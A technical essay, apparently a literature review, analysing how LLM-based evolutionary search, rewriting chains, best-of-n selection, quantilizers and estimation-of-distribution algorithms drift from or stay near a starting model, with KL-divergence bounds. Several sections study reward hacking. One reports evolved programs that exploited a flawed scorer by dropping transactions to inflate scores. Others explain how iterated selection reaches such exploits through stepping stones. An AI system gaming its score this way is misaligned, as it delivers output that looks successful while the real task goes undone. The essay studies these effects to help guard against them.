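The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at temperature 1, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain had about 10 skeletons. Another 150 chains used classical subtree mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, and averaged about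 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons.

Small differences in wording had large effects. Starting from the small program, which is a single action, five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each yielded only 4 distinct programs in 300 steps. Asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" yielded 41. Gurkan and colleagues then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium program:

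| Instruction | Mean distinct programs | Mean distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as subtree mutation did. In the main experiment, the only chain that used this instruction and started from the same program produced just 162 programs, so that experiment's counts for individual wordings are rough.

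The results also depended on the model. Gurkan and colleagues tested seven models, running one chain for each of the four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 distinct programs and a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 distinct programs, counting the starting one, so it never repeated a program in that chain. They tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. Most of the seven still converged, but without repeated runs this is weak evidence about any one model.

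Edit size may explain part of the gap in skeletons. A blind operator that swapped one action or direction at a time would never leave its first skeleton, whereas subtree mutation often changes the structure. Small edits may also explain why some chains from the small program found only 4 programs, since swapping a single action leaves few alternatives. Repetition from the medium program is harder to explain by small edits. That program has 11 actions and directions to swap, which allow nearly a million combinations, yet three of the four repeated instructions yielded only about 50 programs on average.

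A low count of distinct states can also mean that the chain never moved away from its starting program. A random generator made the starting programs, so a chain that shows one skeleton for 300 steps has kept a structure the model did not choose. This inertia is nearly the opposite of a pull toward the model's habits. Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct states within each chain, which does not show whether chains from different starts converge.

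Other chains moved before they settled. One went through a series of programs and then spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two of them. Some stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a different group and stalled again. A chain that has stalled may therefore not have reached its equilibrium.

### Chains of text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, compared chains that started from 20 different human-written texts. They told six models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and ran five 50-step chains for each combination of text, model and instruction. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

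They located each attractor by fitting a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. Suppose the final length is 800 characters plus one fifth of the initial length. A text of 1,000 characters then stays at 1,000, and any other text ends up one fifth as far from 1,000 as it began. The attractor is at 1,000 characters, and its strength, defined as one minus the slope, is 0.8. The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property.

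Attraction was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". This is compatible with the program chains, where a more open-ended instruction kept the model exploring. An attractor's strength describes how little of the initial text's character survives, which is separate from how varied the chain is, as measured by the number of distinct outputs. An open-ended instruction can take a chain away from its start quickly and still let it produce varied outputs.

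Texts can match on all four properties the method measures and have nothing else in common. The method also fits a straight line, which gives one attractor even where there are two, and positivity under the two Llama models split into two peaks. Still, the chains show that the effect of a single edit is a poor guide to the effect of repeated edits. In one condition, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first step, but Llama-3-8B's were much less toxic after nine steps.

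In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase human-written text for 15 rounds and found that each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. They measured this with a score based on the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, where 1 means the text repeats exactly every second round. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. This two-round cycle persisted when they switched prompts or models between rounds.

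The task helps explain the cycle, since a paraphrase must differ from its input but keep the meaning, and the text from two rounds ago already meets both requirements. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the version before its input and asked it to avoid repeating either one, the cycle grew to three steps.

However, these chains included selection. By default, Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases per round and kept the most probable, which favors predictable text. Choosing at random among the candidates weakened the cycle.

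In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by generating one rephrasing per step for 50 steps. When the model always took the most likely next token, chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the chains produced new sentences for much longer. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 steps, though individual sentences often did. Exact cycles may therefore occur mostly in short texts and when sampling has little randomness.

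### Chains of images and captions

Loops that alternate between images and text can lose most of their original content. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, describes an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau, who had one model generate an image, another caption it, and the first generate a new image from the caption. One chain began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a military action and ended with an empty, formally furnished room. Across 700 chains and seven temperature settings, the images converged on 12 motifs, according to a summary by Gurkan and colleagues. The motifs included city skylines, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes.

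Hintze attributes much of this to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. The pattern held for four image generators and four captioning models, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Elgammal offers a further explanation that would also apply to human artists and captioners. A caption always omits details, so only what survives translation from image to text and back can persist.

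In longer runs the images settled after about 100 loops, but some chains switched to another motif several hundred loops later, so shorter tests can miss such changes. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that consecutive images in a similar loop were generally close from the second round on, and gives this as the reason for running the loop only once in its main experiments. But consecutive images would also be close if the chain were drifting slowly.

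### The equilibrium is not the starting model

Geng and colleagues note that the KL divergence from a Markov chain's current distribution to a stationary distribution never increases. This does not support implicit regularization toward the starting model $p$, because the stationary distribution is the equilibrium of the edits, which may differ from $p$. A chain that begins with samples from $p$ has zero divergence from $p$, so if the equilibrium is different, moving toward it means moving away from $p$. In the example with loops and recursion, the chain ends 0.21 nats from $p$ with no score involved.

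The equilibrium is unlikely to match the starting model exactly because it depends on the prompt. For a given task, the starting model is one distribution, but each edit instruction can produce a different equilibrium, and at most one of these different equilibria can equal the starting model. Without evidence about the bare task, we don't know which instruction comes closest. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running selection-free chains to find prompts that keep the chain exploring, which helps with search but does not measure distance from the starting model.

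An equilibrium can also be far from the starting model in KL divergence while containing only ordinary text. Suppose a chain settles permanently on one 500-token solution with a surprisal of 0.16 nats per token, the median in the mathematics samples of Xu and colleagues. The chain is then 80 nats from the starting model. Alternating equally between two such solutions reduces the distance by only 0.7 nats. The distance is large because KL divergence counts lost variety, even when the remaining text is ordinary. An explicit KL penalty would discourage this collapse, whereas an operator that keeps returning to a few forms causes it.

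The experiments on rewriting chains mostly don't settle whether the forms a model drifts toward are ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity fell as paraphrasing went on, but they computed the perplexity of each paraphrase given the previous one. The drop shows that the edits became more predictable, but not that the texts are probable given the task alone.

The choice of reference model also matters. Perez and colleagues compared base versions of two models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions had attractors at shorter and harder texts. A search run with such a model may therefore settle near habits that fine-tuning introduced, even if the developer wants it to stay close to the pretrained model.

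A pull toward the model's habits doesn't favor good answers either. The telephone chains became less toxic, which most developers would welcome, but the prime minister disappeared from the image chain. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, a news classifier trained on paraphrases chosen for being less predictable reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the most predictable paraphrases. If nothing scores the outputs, a correct program has no advantage over a broken one that the model is equally likely to write.

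## How far can selection move the search from the starting model?

The simplest search that uses a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n independent outputs from the starting model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. It doesn't edit the outputs, so only selection can move it away from the starting model, and basic probability limits how far.

### Best-of-n

To return an output $y$, the procedure must first draw it. Each draw produces $y$ with probability $p(y)$, so the chance of drawing it at least once in $n$ attempts is at most $n$ times that. If $q_n$ is the distribution of the returned output, then

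$$q_n(y)\le 1-(1-p(y))^n\le n\,p(y).$$

Selection therefore can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely as before, however well it scores. This limit holds for any way of picking the winner, including a softened version that picks among the $n$ draws at random with weights proportional to $e^{\beta f}$, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

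KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so it cannot exceed $\log n$. A closer look lowers the limit by almost one nat. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's probability that lies on outputs scoring no higher than $y$. If scores vary continuously, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,p)=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

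For $n=1{,}000$ this is 5.9 nats. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had long quoted it as exact. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, the formula is exact if no two outputs share a score and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

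That cannot happen with finitely many outputs, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is nearly exact when scores don't tie and every output has a probability well below $1/n^2$. Long programs can come close to meeting these conditions, but short answers may not. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and only "yes" earns a point, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$.

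### Quantilizers and two exploits

The limit of $n$ is also the basis of the safety argument for quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer picks any given action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution would. If actions have hidden harms, the expected harm rises by at most the same factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a quantilizer that uses the top 10% and does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution. Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q=1/n$, so it returns an exploit of base probability $e$ with probability at most $ne$.

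If an exploit has probability one in a million under the starting model, best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, even if it outscores every other output. If another exploit makes up 5% of the model's outputs, best-of-100 draws it at least once with probability $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, and returns it if it outscores the honest answers. Even 14 draws are more likely than not to include it. For best-of-100, the limit $ne$ (the number of draws times the exploit's probability) is 5, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

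The cost guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are mostly harms. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits that offset large hidden harms, the base distribution can look safe on average while the top fraction contains only the harmful actions. Carey shows that the guarantee fails when hidden effects have no upper limit. Carey also tested quantilizers that used human play as the base in three simulated games with a flawed score. They all did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the score, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one game.

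### Selection over many generations

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the factors by which selection raises an action's probability multiply across rounds. An agent that picks from the top eighth in each of two rounds can make some pairs of actions 64 times as likely. Evolutionary search also repeats selection, in every generation.

Take an idealized search that keeps the top share $s$ of its candidates and then draws the next generation from exactly the distribution of the survivors. After one generation, that distribution is the starting model restricted to its top share $s$, with each remaining probability multiplied by $1/s$. The next selection keeps the top share $s$ of what is left, which is the top $s^2$ of the starting model. After $T$ generations, no output is more than $(1/s)^T$ times likelier than at the start, and the divergence is

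$$\mathrm{KL}=T\log(1/s).$$

The search has become a quantilizer with $q=s^T$. If it evaluates 100 candidates in each of 20 generations and keeps the top 10%, it uses as many evaluations as best-of-2,000 but has a far larger allowance:

| | Best-of-2,000 | 20 generations of 100, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Largest increase in any output's probability | 2,000 times | $10^{20}$ times |
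| Limit on KL from the starting model | 6.6 nats | 46 nats |
| Limit on the gain in average score | 3.6σ | 9.6σ |

The last row uses a result from Mroueh. If the starting model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average score can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Multiplying the KL by seven therefore raises this limit by a factor of less than three. Heavier tails allow larger gains, and an exploit that scores far above any honest answer creates such a tail.

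How far selection can move the search also depends on how evenly the survivors reproduce. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that when only a share $s$ of a population reproduces, one round of selection moves the population by at least $\log(1/s)$, and by exactly that much when all survivors leave equally many offspring. If ten of 100 candidates reproduce equally, the population moves 2.3 nats. If one candidate produces all the offspring, it moves 4.6 nats.

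### What the idealization leaves out

No real search can sample exactly from the distribution its survivors come from. After 20 generations that distribution would be the top $10^{-20}$ of the starting model, and ten surviving programs give very little information about the rest of it. If the search only copied its survivors, it could never return anything outside the first 100 candidates, so the whole run would amount to best-of-100, which moves at most 3.6 nats from the starting model. Any further movement depends on the variation operator. Some searches refit a probability model to the survivors, but self-variation edits them.

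A form of the limit still holds for real edits and small populations if the baseline is the same search with parents picked at random. Suppose that each child has one parent, that its prompt shows no other candidate, and that all survivors are equally likely to be chosen as parents. Keeping the top share $s$ makes any candidate at most $1/s$ times as likely to become a parent as a random choice would. The operator edits a parent the same way however it was picked, so after $T$ generations, any text is on average at most $(1/s)^T$ times as common as in the baseline.

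A search with random parents is a chain of rewriting without selection, like those Gurkan and colleagues ran, and it can still drift away from the starting model. The limit of 46 nats therefore applies only to what selection adds to the operator's drift, not to the total distance from the starting model.

Edits can also undo what selection gains. Suppose a trick appears in 5% of the starting model's outputs and raises the score, but editing removes it from half of the children whose parents had it. Within a few generations, all ten survivors have the trick, but only about half of their children do, and this repeats in every later generation. Selection uses 2.3 nats each generation, while the population's use of the trick stays about 0.8 nats from the starting model's.

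Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) studied this effect in genomes. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, they measure the KL divergence between a population under selection and the same population without it. They prove a limit on its growth per generation, proportional to the population's size and to a measure of how much fitness varies within it. In their simulations with mutation, the divergence eventually stopped growing even though selection continued at full strength, because selection was then only repairing the damage from mutation. They also note that very strong selection can speed up early progress but reduce the long-run response, because it uses up the population's diversity.

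### Stepping stones

Iteration can make the one-in-a-million exploit likely. Suppose the exploit takes three changes to a program, and each change raises the score above anything honest edits achieve. Suppose the model makes each change 1% of the time once the earlier ones are in place. A loop that draws 300 edits of its best program finds the next change with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%. Three such rounds find all three changes 86% of the time if later edits rarely undo earlier changes. Drawing 900 independent attempts from the model, given only the task, would find the exploit at most 0.09% of the time.

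The loop gets most of its advantage from partial rewards. If only the finished exploit scored, selection would not favor programs with one or two of the changes. An exploit's base probability is therefore a poor guide to its risk under iterated search. The risk depends more on the probability of the least likely step on some path where the score keeps rising.

Statisticians use the same principle to estimate the probability of rare events. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) break a rare event into levels, so that its probability is a product of much larger conditional probabilities. The algorithm repeatedly discards the simulations that progressed least and replaces them with new ones started beyond the current level. For a one-in-a-billion event, direct simulation needs about $10^9/\epsilon^2$ runs to reach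 a relative error of $\epsilon$. The idealized splitting method needs about $450/\epsilon^2$, not counting the computation needed for sorting. But it assumes exact sampling beyond each level, which Bréhier and colleagues call "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint".

One scorer rewarded partial cheating in this way. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies on several tasks. One task asks for a program that orders database transactions so that they finish quickly. The scorer checked that the proposed order contained no repeats, but not that it contained every transaction. Leaving out more transactions generally shortened the schedule, so each further omission could raise the score. The best program from one strategy, OpenEvolve, dropped about 45 of 100 transactions in one of three workloads. The best program from another, AdaEvolve,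 kept only one transaction in each workload and scored more than four times as high.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs reached that extreme version. In a follow-up, the best of 8,000 independent samples for the same task scored about a fifth as much. This fits the stepping-stone account but doesn't establish it. There is a 45% chance that 8,000 independent draws would all miss an exploit with a base probability of one in 10,000. AdaEvolve also found this exploit early, so the path to it may have been short.

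### Do real searches use the larger allowance?

One way to find out is to give independent sampling the same budget as the search. If the best of 8,000 independent samples scores as well as an evolved program, outputs of that quality probably make up at least roughly 1 in 8,000 of what the starting model writes, so reaching that quality requires a move of only about 9 nats. The evolved program itself may still be much further away, since programs with equal scores can differ in surprisal.

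The follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), makes this comparison on five tasks. Earlier comparisons usually gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of candidate programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and often part of the archive, so one evolved candidate used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as one independent sample. Oved and colleagues replayed 600 runs of the three strategies with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and compared them with independent samples at equal token use, after removing known exploits. The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best independent score, as a range over the three strategies, and includes the paper's repeats with other models.

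| Task | gpt-5-mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spread points in a triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Planning data broadcasts | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

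With gpt-5-mini, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and strategy. The three exceptions were all on the Heilbronn problem, where improving a good arrangement keeps producing gains. Independent sampling compared less well with Gemini, so the tasks alone don't explain the small margins. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total budget. Evolution was still improving then, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds.

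A small margin in score can also matter a great deal in mathematics, where a new record may differ from the old one in the fifth decimal place. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with many components, on four of them. A method that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It used only programs that ran without error but ignored their scores, so it gained from showing the model its previous work with almost no selection. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so individual wins and losses are uncertain.

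Beck and colleagues found a clearer benefit from selection when they compared their loop with repeated edits of the original program, using the same number of model outputs for each. On circle packing, only versions of the loop reached the top scores. The loop also did best at minimizing the overlap between a function and its complement, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the task about sets of integers. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so unequal prompt length is less likely to explain these results than it would be for a system with an archive.

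Even a successful run may use few rounds of selection. For the overlap problem, Beck and colleagues could spend the same budget on 80 rounds of 64 children or 10 rounds of 512, and the 10-round version was one of the two best methods. Pelleriti and colleagues found a median of 6 edits on mathematical tasks, which also implies a limit. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6 of a run's 100 iterations, so if each edit depended only on its parent, selection made a winner with 6 edits at most 1.2 billion times more likely than six unselected edits would have. That limit is 21 nats, well above the 3.6 for best-of-100 but far below what 100 full generations of selection would allow.

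*Evolution or Illusion?* also reports that one strategy did best on the server task with 60 iterations per run, out of a maximum of 200, and that AdaEvolve did best on transaction scheduling with 40. AdaEvolve probably did best with so few because it found the exploit early, and no schedule without the exploit could then score higher. For most other combinations of task and strategy, the best runs used more than 100 iterations.

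## What do estimation-of-distribution algorithms show about keeping a prior?

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs) are a practical counterpart to the idealized search that draws each generation from the distribution of the previous generation's survivors. Larrañaga, Etxeberria and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Optimization by Learning and Simulation of Bayesian Networks*, point out that EDAs have no mutation or crossover operators, because every new candidate comes from a model fitted to the survivors. In simple EDAs this model is a list of numbers, so we can calculate how far it moves from its starting point and what limits that movement.

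### One generation of a simple EDA

The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) searches over strings of $n$ bits. Its model treats the positions as independent and has one number for each, called a frequency, which gives the chance of a 1 there. The algorithm starts with every frequency at 1/2. In each generation it samples $\lambda$ strings, selects the $\mu$ best and sets each frequency to the share of 1s at that position among them. It then discards the strings and keeps only the frequencies (Krejca and Witt, 2018, *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*).

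Suppose the score is the number of 1s in a four-bit string, and the algorithm samples eight strings and selects four. If those four are 1101, 1011, 1110 and 1100, the new frequencies of 1s at each position are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The chance of sampling the best string, 1111, has risen from 1/16 to 3/16. But every later string will have a 1 in the first position, so that frequency can never change. This does no harm here, but if the best string began with a 0, the algorithm could no longer reach it.

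Most theoretical work therefore adds margins, which keep each frequency between $1/n$ and $1-1/n$. *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) uses these margins. In the example, the margin lowers the first frequency from 1 to 3/4.

UMDA doesn't use the old frequencies when it computes new ones. A variant called population-based incremental learning (PBIL) moves each frequency only a fraction $\rho$ of the way toward its value among the survivors. The starting value of 1/2 still fades, but more gradually. With $\rho=0.1$, its direct weight after 50 generations is about 0.5%.

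### Language model crossover as an EDA

Meyerson and colleagues prove that language model crossover combined with selection is an EDA if the whole population goes into the prompt. Prompting the language model with the survivors gives a distribution over continuations, which plays the role of UMDA's frequencies. Continuations sampled from this distribution are the next candidates, and selection picks the survivors for the next prompt. The proof regroups the steps of the loop into building a model, sampling and selecting. It holds for any language model, even one that ignores the survivors, so it doesn't show that the implicit model fits the survivors well.

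Meyerson and colleagues generated six-bit strings from random frequencies, put them in a prompt, and compared the language model's probabilities for each bit with the frequencies UMDA would compute from the same strings. The gap shrank as they added more parent strings to the prompt. Unlike in a standard EDA, however, the order of the parents mattered. When they sorted ten-bit parents by ascending number of 1s, the children tended to have more 1s than when the order was descending.

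UMDA knows only what its survivors contain, whereas a frozen language model brings the same pretrained weights to every generation. Meyerson and colleagues describe an ideal version that would infer the distribution $D$ maximizing

$$p(D)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(x_i\mid D),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the parents and $p(D)$ is the prior, meaning how plausible the distribution was before the model read any parents. A language model can therefore reintroduce a feature that no survivor has, which UMDA without margins cannot do.

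However, the prior is only one factor in this product, and each parent adds another. The more parents the prompt holds, the less influence the prior has, which fits the shrinking gap in the six-bit test. Filling the prompt with high-scoring candidates therefore produces a better EDA but weakens the pull toward the prior.

Meyerson and colleagues also prove that a fixed model could imitate any variation operator, given a suitable prompt and the ability to run arbitrary programs. Frozen weights alone therefore aren't guaranteed to restrain variation, though ordinary prompts may fall far short of what the proof allows in principle.

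### Drift, margins and priors

An EDA can also move far from its starting distribution without any influence from the score. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr and Zheng, 2019) studies a neutral bit, one that has no effect on the score. The bit's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but each generation estimates it from only $\mu$ survivors, and the sampling errors accumulate. If the frequency is $p$, its variance after one generation of UMDA is $p(1-p)/\mu$. The frequency wanders until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. Doerr and Zheng prove that this takes a number of generations proportional to $\mu$ on average. For PBIL, they find that the time for a frequency to approach 0 or 1 is proportional to $\mu/\rho^2$, so a lower learning rate $\rho$ delays drift but doesn't prevent it.

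This is genetic drift, and GPT-4o-mini's coin-flip chains drifted like a neutral bit with ten survivors. With that many survivors, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ falls by 10% per generation, so about 12% of the initial variation remains after 20 generations. Each neutral bit that becomes fixed moves the model $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from its uniform start. A hundred of them move it 69 nats, though none affects the score.

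Drift can also make the search fail. In *Scaling of Probability-Based Optimization Algorithms*, Shapiro tests a form of PBIL that learns from the best string in each generation. On a problem where one string scores 1 and all others score 0, the learning rate must be below about $2^{-(L-1)}$ for strings of $L$ bits, or about 0.0005 for 12 bits. With faster learning, the frequencies usually drift to some other string before the algorithm finds the right one.

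One of Shapiro's remedies is to enforce detailed balance, called reversibility in Li's result. When the score is flat, moves away from 1/2 then no longer outpace moves back toward it. With this change, the algorithm found the special string in every simulation, with strings of 8 to 12 bits and learning rates up to 0.4. Shapiro's other remedy, credited to Heinz Mühlenbein, adds a prior to the estimate.

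Suppose $m$ of $l$ survivors have a 1 at some position. Instead of setting the frequency to $m/l$, the algorithm adds $c$ imaginary survivors, half of them with a 1:

$$\hat p=\frac{m+c/2}{l+c}.$$

*MOEA/D-GM* (2015) cites a theorem that this has the same expected effect as using $m/l$ and then flipping each bit with probability $(c/2)/(l+c)$. To see why, rewrite the estimate as

$$\hat p=\frac{l}{l+c}\cdot\frac{m}{l}+\frac{c}{l+c}\cdot\frac12.$$

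This is the frequency that results from copying a survivor's bit but redrawing it from a fair coin in a fraction $c/(l+c)$ of cases. Half of those redraws change the bit, which gives the mutation rate in the theorem. If all ten survivors have a 1 and $c=2$, the frequency of 1s becomes 11/12, the same as with a mutation rate of 1/12. With 100 survivors, the same prior corresponds to a mutation rate of about 1%.

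As in iterated learning, the prior continues to have an effect because the algorithm reapplies it in every generation. Larrañaga and colleagues also reapply a prior in this way, with the equivalent of $c=2$ for each binary variable. A frozen language model reapplies its prior every time too, but its prior favors text it has learned to write rather than random bits.

Margins and small priors keep a model able to change without keeping it near its starting distribution. If each of 100 bits has a frequency of 0.99, the upper margin, the model produces the all-1s string 37% of the time, compared with less than one time in $10^{30}$ at the start. It is then 64 nats from its uniform start, out of a possible 69.

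The distance also depends on the kind of model the algorithm fits. Doerr and Krejca (2023), in *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima*, use a score that counts how many adjacent pairs of bits match. With 100 bits there are 50 pairs, and $2^{50}$ strings match in all of them. A model that spreads its probability evenly over these strings is 35 nats from the uniform start, while one that puts all its probability on a single string is 69 nats away. Doerr and Krejca prove that a model with independent positions must concentrate in a small region to have a reasonable chance of sampling an optimum. An EDA that let each bit depend on one other bit produced roughly 10,000 to 45,000 optima per run at most of the lengths they tried, and never the same one twice.

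A language model can represent far richer dependencies, so it doesn't have to collapse onto one program to score well. Whether it still collapses depends on the prompt, as the chains of program edits showed.

### Why small steps don't keep a search close

Limiting how much the model changes in each generation may not keep it near the start. Relative entropy policy search, a method from reinforcement learning, limits the KL divergence between successive distributions. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, object that such a limit provides "no global constraint in the sense of a prior".

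The tilt shows why. Suppose each update maximizes the average score minus $1/\beta$ times the divergence from the previous distribution $q_t$. By the same derivation as before, with $q_t$ in place of the starting model $p$,

$$q_{t+1}(y)\propto q_t(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_T(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{T\beta f(y)}.$$

After $T$ steps, the search reaches the distribution that a penalty for moving away from the starting model would give at $T\beta$. In the earlier example with four outputs, ten steps at $\beta=1$ produce the distribution in the $\beta=10$ column, where the garbled string has 94% of the probability. With that penalty, the search would stay at the distribution in the $\beta=1$ column however many updates it made.

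The sizes of the individual steps barely indicate how far the search has moved from the starting model. In this example the largest step is 0.53 nats and all ten add up to 2.0 nats, yet the search ends 19.5 nats from the starting model. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so small divergences between neighbours can add up to much less than the divergence between the ends. Smaller steps make the discrepancy larger. Halving a small step cuts its divergence to about a quarter, so twice as many steps reach the same place with about half the total.

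Information-geometric optimization generalizes the idea of small steps. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, update a distribution in the direction that gives the most improvement for a given small KL divergence. Their framework includes PBIL as a special case. They argue that this update loses as little diversity as possible, but they still expect the distribution to concentrate around the best-scoring candidates over time. Akimoto and Ollivier (2012), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, prove that step sizes up to 1 steadily improve chosen quantiles of the score. This is useful if the score is right, but if an exploit has the highest score, the same guarantee means steady progress toward the exploit.

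Replacing samples slowly has the same weakness. Brookes and colleagues discuss a method by Gupta and Zou that retrains a generator on a pool of samples and replaces only the oldest ones in each round. Gupta and Zou argue that the generator implicitly stays near its training data if it does not run for too long. That is an argument for implicit regularization, but the regularization comes from stopping early.

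### Conditioning by adaptive sampling

Brookes and colleagues built an EDA for protein design in which the prior's influence does not fade as the search proceeds. The search uses a predictor, a model that estimates a property such as fluorescence from a protein's sequence. Predictors can be badly wrong about sequences unlike their training data, so a search that maximizes the prediction may find sequences that score well but lack the property. This problem is the closest parallel to reward hacking in the EDA literature.

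Their method, conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), starts with a generative model $p(x)$ of ordinary sequences. It aims for $p(x\mid S)$, the distribution of ordinary sequences given that they meet some target $S$. Almost no samples from $p$ would meet a demanding target, so the method approaches it through a series of easier targets $S_t$. In each generation it samples from the current model $q_t$ and fits the next model to the samples with weights

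$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q_t(x)}\,P(S_t\mid x),$$

where $P(S_t\mid x)$ is the predictor's probability that $x$ meets the current target.

The ratio $p(x)/q_t(x)$ reweights samples from $q_t$ so that averaging over them gives the same result as averaging over samples from the prior $p$. If a sequence is 100 times likelier under $q_t$ than under $p$, each copy counts for 1/100. Because of this correction, the target in every generation is $p(x\mid S_t)$. Brookes and colleagues compare this method with DbAS, which is otherwise similar but omits the ratio and so conditions the previous model, rather than $p$, each time.

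Suppose sequence B is 1,000 times less likely than sequence A under the prior. The predictor gives B a 90% chance of meeting a fixed target and A a 50% chance. With the ratio, B stays about 560 times less likely than A. Without it, B becomes 1.8 times more likely relative to A each generation and overtakes A after 12 generations.

In a one-dimensional test, Brookes and colleagues trained a predictor on data from half of the range. Its predictions kept rising in a region where the true value fell toward zero. CbAS put little probability there, and the peak of its target distribution had a higher true value than the point with the highest predicted value. With a second predictor, trained on the whole range, CbAS still found a good region despite the prior.

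The larger test used real protein data and treated the output of a separate model, fitted to that data, as the true quality of any sequence. The predictors and the prior were trained on the same 5,000 sequences, which were among the least fluorescent. The test compared eight methods with three predictors, running each combination three times with a budget of 10,000 sequences.

The three methods with no prior were "clearly led astray" and found sequences with high predicted fluorescence but poor true fluorescence. With CbAS, samples with higher predictions also had higher true values, and its true values were the highest of any method. The failure of DbAS, one of the three methods with no prior, is the most direct evidence that the ratio mattered. However, the true values were still simulated, and each combination was run only three times.

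This success may not carry over to language models. The prior and the predictor were trained on the same data, so a low prior probability was a good sign that the predictor was unreliable. A pretrained language model has no such connection to the program that scores its outputs, and a bug in that program may give high scores to ordinary code.

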